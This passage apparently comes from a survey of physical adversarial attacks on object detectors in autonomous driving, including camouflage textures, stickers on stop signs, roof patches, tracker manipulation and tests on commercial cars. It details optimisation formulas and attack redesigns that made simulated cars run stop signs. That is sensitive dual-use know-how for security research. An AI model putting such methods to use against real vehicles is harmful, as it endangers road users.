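Covering more of the car helped, as the two DAS rows show. But FCA's large lead didn't hold up when other groups moved its texture into a different simulation. *ACTIVE* (2023), a later attack from Suryanto's group, re-rendered the car in a game engine and found FCA much weaker, possibly because light reflected from the metallic paint hid the texture. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), FCA lowered YOLO v3's average precision from 90.17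 to 52.56. In *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it lowered it only from 52.51 to 49.82, even though YOLO v3 is the detector that FCA attacks.

All these tests used simulated cars, so printing can't explain the differences. The camera positions may explain some of them. Lou and colleagues included views from up to 90 degrees above the horizontal, where the detector often misses even an unaltered car.

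### Gradient calibration

Liang and colleagues traced part of the problem to how gradients reach the texture. A distant car fills fewer pixels than a nearby one, so the renderer reads fewer points of the texture, and the points in between get no gradient. In Lu and colleagues' registered frames, a distant pixel influenced the whole patch of texture that it covered. Liang and colleagues achieved a similar effect by giving each skipped point the gradient of the nearest point that the renderer did read, provided it lies within a set radius.

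Liang and colleagues also changed how the attack combines gradients from different views. Expectation over transformation averages them, so they can partly cancel. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) for the view where the attack performs worst and (−1, 1) for an easier view. The average is (0.5, 0.5), because the easier view's gradient cancels half of the harder view's. Liang and colleagues keep the hardest view's gradient and remove the component of the other that lies along the same line, which leaves (0, 1). The average is then (1, 0.5).

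In simulation, YOLO v3's average precision fell to 11.75 without either change, 8.63 with the new way of combining views, 3.45 with the copied gradients and 2.16 with both. Most of the gain came from the copied gradients, which fill the gaps in the texture. The attack was weakest when the camera was level with the car, much as a camera on another vehicle would be. Average precision there was 12.53, whereas the attack was almost perfect from 15 degrees upwards. Liang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the uncovered tyres, which give the detector strong evidence of a car.

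### A car model built from photographs

Lou and colleagues replaced the hand-built car model with 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents an object as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids and adjusts their positions, shapes, opacity and colours until the rendered views match photographs of the object. The rendering is differentiable, so an attacker can then continue the optimization using a detector's loss.

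Standard splatting lets the colour of each ellipsoid vary with the viewing direction, because highlights on a real car also vary this way. An attack can exploit this by giving the same spot on the door one colour from the left and another from the right, which no printer can reproduce. Lou and colleagues therefore separated the surface's own colour from its roughness, metallic sheen and the light falling on it, and let the attack change only the surface colour. This separation also let them vary the light during optimisation, while an image-translation network adjusted the background to match.

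Their other change concerns the choice of views. They divide the possible combinations of angle, distance and light into groups and keep a running score $s_i$ of how badly the attack does in each. The probability of drawing group $i$ next is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, the value Lou and colleagues used, a group with a score of 3 comes up about seven times as often as one with a score of 1. Sampling this way is approximately equivalent to minimising a smooth version of the worst-case loss. Lou and colleagues present the equivalence as exact, which it would be if the scores were just the current losses, but they also include losses from older textures.

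In simulation, the attack lowered YOLO v3's average precision from 52.51 to 2.27. To compare it fairly with older methods, Lou and colleagues built this car from CARLA pictures instead of photographs, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of using photographs. The attack transferred well to Faster R-CNN, where average precision fell from 57.12 to 2.23, but poorly to DINO, where it fell only from 89.93 to 74.21.

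### Results on model cars

None of these groups painted a full-size car. Suryanto and colleagues demonstrated their pattern on a scale model of a Tesla Model 3. Wang and colleagues printed theirs on an office laser printer, stuck it onto a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions at three distances. The table gives the percentage of correct detections.

| Detector | No camouflage | CAMOU | DAS, part of the car | DAS, whole car | FCA |
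|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 | 100 | 72.22 | 100 | 94.44 | 65.28 |
| Faster R-CNN | 88.89 | 44.44 | 65.28 | 43.06 | 24.31 |
| SSD | 78.47 | 40.97 | 52.08 | 43.75 | 29.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 96.53 | 53.48 | 68.06 | 45.83 | 29.17 |

CAMOU did better on the toy than in the simulated test, although printing usually weakens an attack. Perhaps covering a small toy with any busy pattern makes it look less like a car. The trial didn't include a random pattern to test this, so it's unclear how much of FCA's success came from the optimisation.

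Lou and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, because they tested several methods both in simulation and on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They took about 1,200 photographs per method from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to 5 to 12 metres at full size. The table shows the share of YOLO v3's average precision that each camouflage removed, calculated from their scores.

| Camouflage | Removed in simulation | Removed on the model car |
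|---|---|---|
| DTA | 34% | 9% |
| ACTIVE | 63% | 64% |
| Gradient calibration | 77% | 38% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 79% | 62% |
| R-PGA | 96% | 69% |

(RAUCA-E2E is a 2025 attack that simulates weather. Another table in the paper assigns some of the simulated scores to different methods, but ACTIVE has a weaker simulated result than gradient calibration and RAUCA-E2E in both.)

Results in simulation predicted the ranking on the model car poorly. ACTIVE came second there, ahead of methods that had clearly beaten it in simulation. Lou and colleagues overlook this when they call RAUCA-E2E the strongest competitor and report a 6.12-point improvement over it. Their improvement over ACTIVE is 4.43 points.

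Light accounts for much of the gap. Liang and colleagues' camouflage had worked best at simulated night, when the detector's average precision fell to 1.86. On the model car, YOLO v3's average precision was 23.45 in normal light, 63.54 in strong light and 81.51 in low light, where the unaltered car scored 91.69. A rival group took these measurements, but Liang and colleagues also found real conditions harder in their own test on a 1:24 Audi E-Tron.

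### Rendered views and filmed views

Liang and colleagues rendered 20,000 pictures with known camera positions, while Lu and colleagues used 60 or fewer hand-marked frames for each pattern. A simulator can also show the same car in the same light with and without the camouflage, a control that the 2017 road test lacked.

A simulator, however, includes only what its designers put in, unlike real camera footage, and its errors can favour the attacker, as they apparently did for FCA. Building the simulated car from photographs restores some of the missing detail.

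Neither approach reproduces the printer or the finished surface, and both attacks were much weaker in physical tests. Lu and colleagues' signs were far easier to detect once printed, and the best car camouflage left YOLO v3's average precision at 28.40 on the model car, compared with 2.27 in simulation. The model car test also doesn't show how large printed sheets would look on a full-size car, whose bodywork has its own gloss, seams and dirt.

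### Full-size cars seen from above

An aerial camera looks mainly at a car's roof, so a flat patch can be enough. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on real cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They adapted the method of Thys and colleagues, including the penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns, and optimised the patches on photographs of the test sites. One design was a 119 by 84 cm sheet for the roof, and the other was three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

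The table compares the average box confidence of YOLO v3, retrained on overhead pictures, with and without a patch. A value of 0.25 means that the patch removed three quarters of the confidence.

| Place | Car | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, parked in sun | Grey | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Side street, parked in sun | White | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Car park, sun | Grey | 0.509 | not tested |
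| Car park, sun | White | 0.746 | not tested |
| Car park, shade | Blue | 0.208 | not tested |

The roof patches also worked on moving cars in the side street, with values of 0.343 and 0.286. The car-park results are harder to interpret because Du and colleagues did not print a random patch for comparison. In the car-park images, a random pattern added digitally to the roof removed 51% of the box confidence. The printed, optimised patches removed 49% from the grey car and 25% from the white one, so only the blue car's result clearly exceeds what a random pattern might do.

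The physical results that Woo and Lee presented in 2026 are these same measurements. Their table cites the 2021 paper and matches its numbers exactly, so their new evidence is entirely digital. That evidence complicates their conclusion that strips work best in image files and roof patches work best once printed. In image files, strips removed more box confidence (85.51% compared with 72.59%), but the roof patch lowered mAP slightly further (to 5.98 compared with 7.46).

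The same conflict affects their finding that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation doesn't help. The roof patch lowered box confidence by 72.59% when optimised without simulated weather, but by only 53.76% when optimised with it. Yet mAP was lower with simulated weather in all six comparisons, which suggests a stronger attack. Du and colleagues printed only patches optimised without weather, so the question remains unsettled for printed patches.

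## Tests on complete driving systems and commercial cars

Before a vehicle acts, its software links detections from successive frames, decides whether an object is there and plans when to brake. An attack may therefore fool the detector in most frames without affecting the vehicle, or make it stop by fooling the detector in only a few. From 2019, researchers studied how attacks affect the whole system, using recorded video, a driving simulator and commercial cars. Much of this work re-tested the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and a stronger attack, designed for YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

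### Hidden and invented signs at up to 25 metres

Zhao and colleagues built both a disappearance attack and a creation attack. Their disappearance attack uses stickers that cover 20% to 25% of a real stop sign, and for a box on the sign it minimises

$$L = \alpha\,C + \beta\,p + \frac{c}{\lVert v - v'\rVert^2}$$

Here $C$ is the box confidence and $p$ the stop-sign probability. The vectors $v$ and $v'$ are averaged features from the detector's hidden layers for a clean sign and the altered sign in the same scene. The last term shrinks as $v$ and $v'$ move apart, so the attack disturbs the sign's features before they reach the output.

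They also made more realistic scenes by taking photographs of stop signs and roads from the web and pasting in the altered sign, with its pole, where a real one stood or would stand. In outdoor video filmed from straight ahead, between 5 and 25 metres away, stickers optimised over random backgrounds hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 31% of frames. Using the realistic scenes instead raised this to 53%, and adding the feature term raised it to 60%. The 92.4% in the paper's abstract matches an indoor recording.

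In one outdoor comparison, the stickers fooled YOLO v3 in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, but in only 53% when it had one. This supports the 2017 argument by Lu and colleagues that context helps a detector, and it means that tests on a sign without a pole can overstate how well an attack works.

The creation attack uses a 60 cm poster with one pattern nested inside another. From far away, the whole poster covers few pixels and works as a single pattern. Up close, the centre alone covers about as many pixels, so the optimisation changes only the centre when the simulated camera is near. Both patterns target the part of YOLO v3 that detects small objects, which relies on fewer pixels and is easier to fool.

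The stickers worked better from farther away, hiding the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres, averaged over angles of 0 to 60 degrees. YOLO v3 missed an unaltered sign in about 15% of frames in the farther range and almost none in the nearer one, so ordinary errors explain little of the effect. The poster worked better close up, with a success rate above 98% at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day.

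In the road tests, a passenger filmed the sign with a phone as the car approached from 25 metres. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Speed | Straight road | Crossroads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 6 km/h | 75% | 64% |
| Disappearance | 30 km/h | 72% | 60% |
| Creation | 6 km/h | 63% | 81% |
| Creation | 30 km/h | 76% | 78% |

Speed made little difference, which resolves one doubt about the earlier recordings made at walking pace. But the detector processed the video separately and did not control the car.

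### What a tracker does with missed frames

Most driving systems pass detections to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. A standard tracker uses a Kalman filter to predict the object's box in the next frame from its position and velocity. The tracker then matches the prediction to a new detection that overlaps it, and uses that detection to correct the position and velocity. If the detector misses the object, the tracker keeps using the prediction.

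Two settings control this. The tracker starts a track only after $H$ detections in a row, which filters out brief false alarms, and deletes it only after $R$ misses in a row. Suppose $H$ is 2 and $R$ is 3. In each of these invented sequences, the detector misses the sign in six of ten frames (D marks a detection and a dash marks a miss).

| Frames 1 to 10 | Result |
|---|---|
| D D – – D – – D – – | The tracker follows the sign from frame 2 to the end |
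| D D D – – – – – – D | The tracker deletes the sign at frame 6 |
| – D – – D – D – D – | The tracker never starts a track |

An attack that makes the detector miss an object in 60% of frames may therefore fail completely or succeed completely against the whole driving system. An attack that works in most frames would defeat the majority vote that Lu and colleagues suggested in 2017, but it may not defeat a tracker.

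Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, applied this reasoning to settings recommended for a camera at 30 frames per second, $H = 6$ and $R = 60$. To erase an object, an attack has to make the detector miss it in 60 consecutive frames. Missing it in 59 of the 60, or 98.3%, would not be enough, and they knew of no attack that came close to that rate. If each frame had an independent 98% chance of a miss, the detector would miss the object in all 60 frames only about 30% of the time.

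This requirement applies to an object that the tracker already follows, such as a car ahead. A vandal would alter a stop sign before the attacked car arrives, so the attack can also succeed by keeping the detector from detecting the sign six times in a row, which is much easier. The 98% figure therefore overstates the success rate needed to hide a sign from the start of the approach.

Zhao and colleagues' results show that misses also come in runs. Besides overall rates, they reported the highest attack success rate over 100 consecutive frames at distances of more than 10 metres. For most of their sticker designs outdoors, this was above 93% for YOLO v3 and about 99% for Faster R-CNN. These long runs were partly due to slow filming. The camera covered about 24 metres in at least 600 frames, so 100 frames corresponded to at most 4 metres, while a car at 30 km/h travels 28 metres in the same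 time.

Jia and colleagues also attacked the tracker by removing an object's real box and creating a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker then calculates a sideways velocity and keeps moving the track in that direction. When the real box returns, it no longer matches the old track, so the object is missing until the tracker has counted six new detections. Meanwhile, the false track can persist for two seconds. A parked car might seem to pull out, or a car ahead might seem to leave the lane.

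In 20 video clips, the attack needed two to three altered frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, whereas an attack that only removed boxes succeeded at most 25% of the time. However, Jia and colleagues chose the clips by hand, and they inserted a separately computed patch into each frame digitally and never tested a printed one.

Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, used the deletion setting to develop a defence. Their software compares the detector's output on each frame with its output on a slightly degraded copy, and treats a disagreement as an attack only if it lasts long enough to affect the tracker.

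### Stop signs in a simulated driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) connected the detector to a tracker, a route planner and brakes. They re-tested Eykholt and colleagues' stickers on YOLO v2, Zhao and colleagues' signs on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and a 2022 attack called FTE on YOLO v3 and YOLO v5.

The researchers printed the signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 to measure how often each detector found each sign at each distance. They then simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, with the software randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates. If the detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.

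None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign, although on average they had fooled the detectors in about 45% of frames. The reason was usually that they failed where it mattered. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 m/s) and a hard 6 m/s², that is 15 metres. Zhao and colleagues' sign worked well beyond 25 metres, but YOLO v3 found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, in time for the car to brake.

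The per-frame success rates also overstated the effect of the attacks. Wang and colleagues report a 71.2% success rate for the old stickers against YOLO v2. By the same calculation, YOLO v2 missed an unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, because it hardly ever detected one more than 20 metres away. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

The zero violation rate did not hold in every setup. FTE caused violations at 35 miles an hour when Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes. With a gentle deceleration of 3.4 m/s², the car ran the stop sign in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. A car braking this gently has to start 36 metres from the sign, where the attack on YOLO v5 almost always worked. With harder braking, the rate was still zero. The paper gives no figure for an unaltered sign under gentle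 braking, so some of these failures may not be due to the attack.

Random deletion is a simplification too. It breaks up long runs of misses, which helps the tracker keep an existing track, but it also breaks up runs of detections, which makes a new track harder to start, so the simulation could err in either direction.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. Earlier methods sampled all sign sizes in the image equally often. But a sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records many more frames with a small sign than with a large one. The number of frames at size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$, so a sign 25 pixels wide gets four times the weight of one 50 pixels wide. The new attacks sampled sizes in these proportions and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop. The table shows how often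 the car ran the sign, with ten runs for each entry.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 worked at 25 miles an hour only after Wang and colleagues added total variation, the smoothness term used to design the 2018 stickers. Slower cars are harder to fool because they need less distance to stop, so the attack has to keep the sign hidden until the car is closer. All these attacks required access to the detector.

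The attacks were more effective with pedestrians than with stop signs. The original pattern from the adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. The patterns were added digitally to real video, and the results include no collision rate for ordinary clothing.

### Four cars on a car park roof

The same five researchers and a new colleague next tested commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, which they did not name. They chose the stickers, Zhao and colleagues' attack and FTE because all three had fooled other detectors in earlier physical tests. None of these attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the researchers who had developed them.

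The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on YOLO v5 and on Faster R-CNN and hoped it would transfer to the cars. They did this for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They drove each car past each sign three times at 5 miles an hour, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

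Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations, and their overall success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

The other two combinations, both tested on the same car's stop-sign function, succeeded in all three runs. One was the 2018 sticker method computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLO v5. An early attack could therefore completely hide a stop sign from a current commercial system whose internals the attackers had never seen. The same car still recognised the altered speed limit signs.

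Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They also tested only what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car would brake.

### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign after a minute. A tracker with the settings above would have deleted it after two seconds. These three cars apparently store the sign's position until they have passed it.

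For such a car, a disappearance attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas a creation attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the success rates of a disappearance attack and a creation attack in segment $j$, the chances of fooling the whole system are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

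With five segments, a disappearance attack that works 80% of the time in each segment succeeds overall 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A creation attack that works only 20% of the time in each segment succeeds overall 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

The researchers applied this to measurements of printed stop signs, using detectors that the attackers had access to and speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour. The stickers fooled the detector in 56.8% of frames, but their estimated success rate for a whole approach was only 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for Zhao and colleagues' disappearance attack. Zhao and colleagues' creation attack fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as their disappearance attack, but its estimated success rate for a whole approach was 87.6%. Nesting one pattern inside another clearly increased the share of frames fooled,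 but raised the success rate per approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

The formula treats the segments as independent, but they are not, since a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 18. It may therefore underestimate how often disappearance attacks succeed and overestimate how often creation attacks do.

Memory can't explain all the failures on the roof either. One of the four cars had lost the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait in the test, yet all six attacks on it failed. Poor transfer is the more likely explanation there, as it was when Lu and colleagues re-tested the classifier signs in 2017. Low speed also made the attacks harder. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres and has many more chances to store the sign than it would at 30. That makes the two successful attacks more impressive, because the car they fooled was one of the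 three with a memory.

These results support the 2017 conclusion by Lu and colleagues that a moving car is hard to fool, but only for attacks that hide signs. If a car stores sign positions, an occasional false detection is enough to put a sign on the dashboard, so a pattern that works only occasionally is more of a nuisance than Lu and colleagues expected. The car's movement also gives an attack that creates false signs more chances to succeed. Later warnings focused on hiding stop signs, which is harder than creating false ones.

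### Creation attacks and newer systems

An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a production car in real driving. FTE also fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in the roof test, which is a reason not to generalise from one car.

The strongest recent result is a creation attack by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025). *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a 97% success rate on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands. The method, DiffSign, uses an image generator instead of optimising pixels directly. The attacker describes a sign but changes its most recognisable features, for instance replacing the word "STOP" with a painted ghost. DiffSign then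 adjusts the generator's starting noise until YOLO v5 detects the sign, while a second loss keeps the picture close to the description.

DiffSign posters transferred unusually well to other detectors. In an outdoor test, stop-sign posters computed on YOLO v5 fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames. In a digital comparison, Zhao and colleagues' creation attack fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, 98.6% of the time, but most other detectors less than 7% of the time. A generated picture may transfer better because it retains features of a real sign that all detectors have learned. However, if a poster is still red and octagonal, mistaking it for a stop sign is less surprising than mistaking an abstract pattern for one.

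In a driving simulator, DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while the older attacks caused none. So even if one brief success is enough for a creation attack, it still needs a pattern that the particular detector responds to.

Tests on people remain further from real driving. Cao and colleagues fixed an A4 patch to a pedestrian's chest, filmed from a car at about 7 km/h and measured how long the person stayed undetected. This duration is more informative than the share of frames in which the detector missed the person. They also ran a good control, in which the detector found the same person holding blank paper with a confidence above 0.9. But the car moved barely faster than walking pace, and the detector was not connected to its brakes.

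In some newer driving systems, one network plans the car's path directly from the camera images, so there is no separate detector or tracker to attack. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Attacks computed separately for each frame produced a collision rate of 38.4%, compared with 13.6% for a single patch used in all frames. One planner had a collision rate of at most 3.7% with the fixed patch but did badly when the attack could change from frame to frame, so its resistance to the patch is weak evidence of general robustness. Because the drives were recorded, the camera's view could not change in response to the planner's mistakes.
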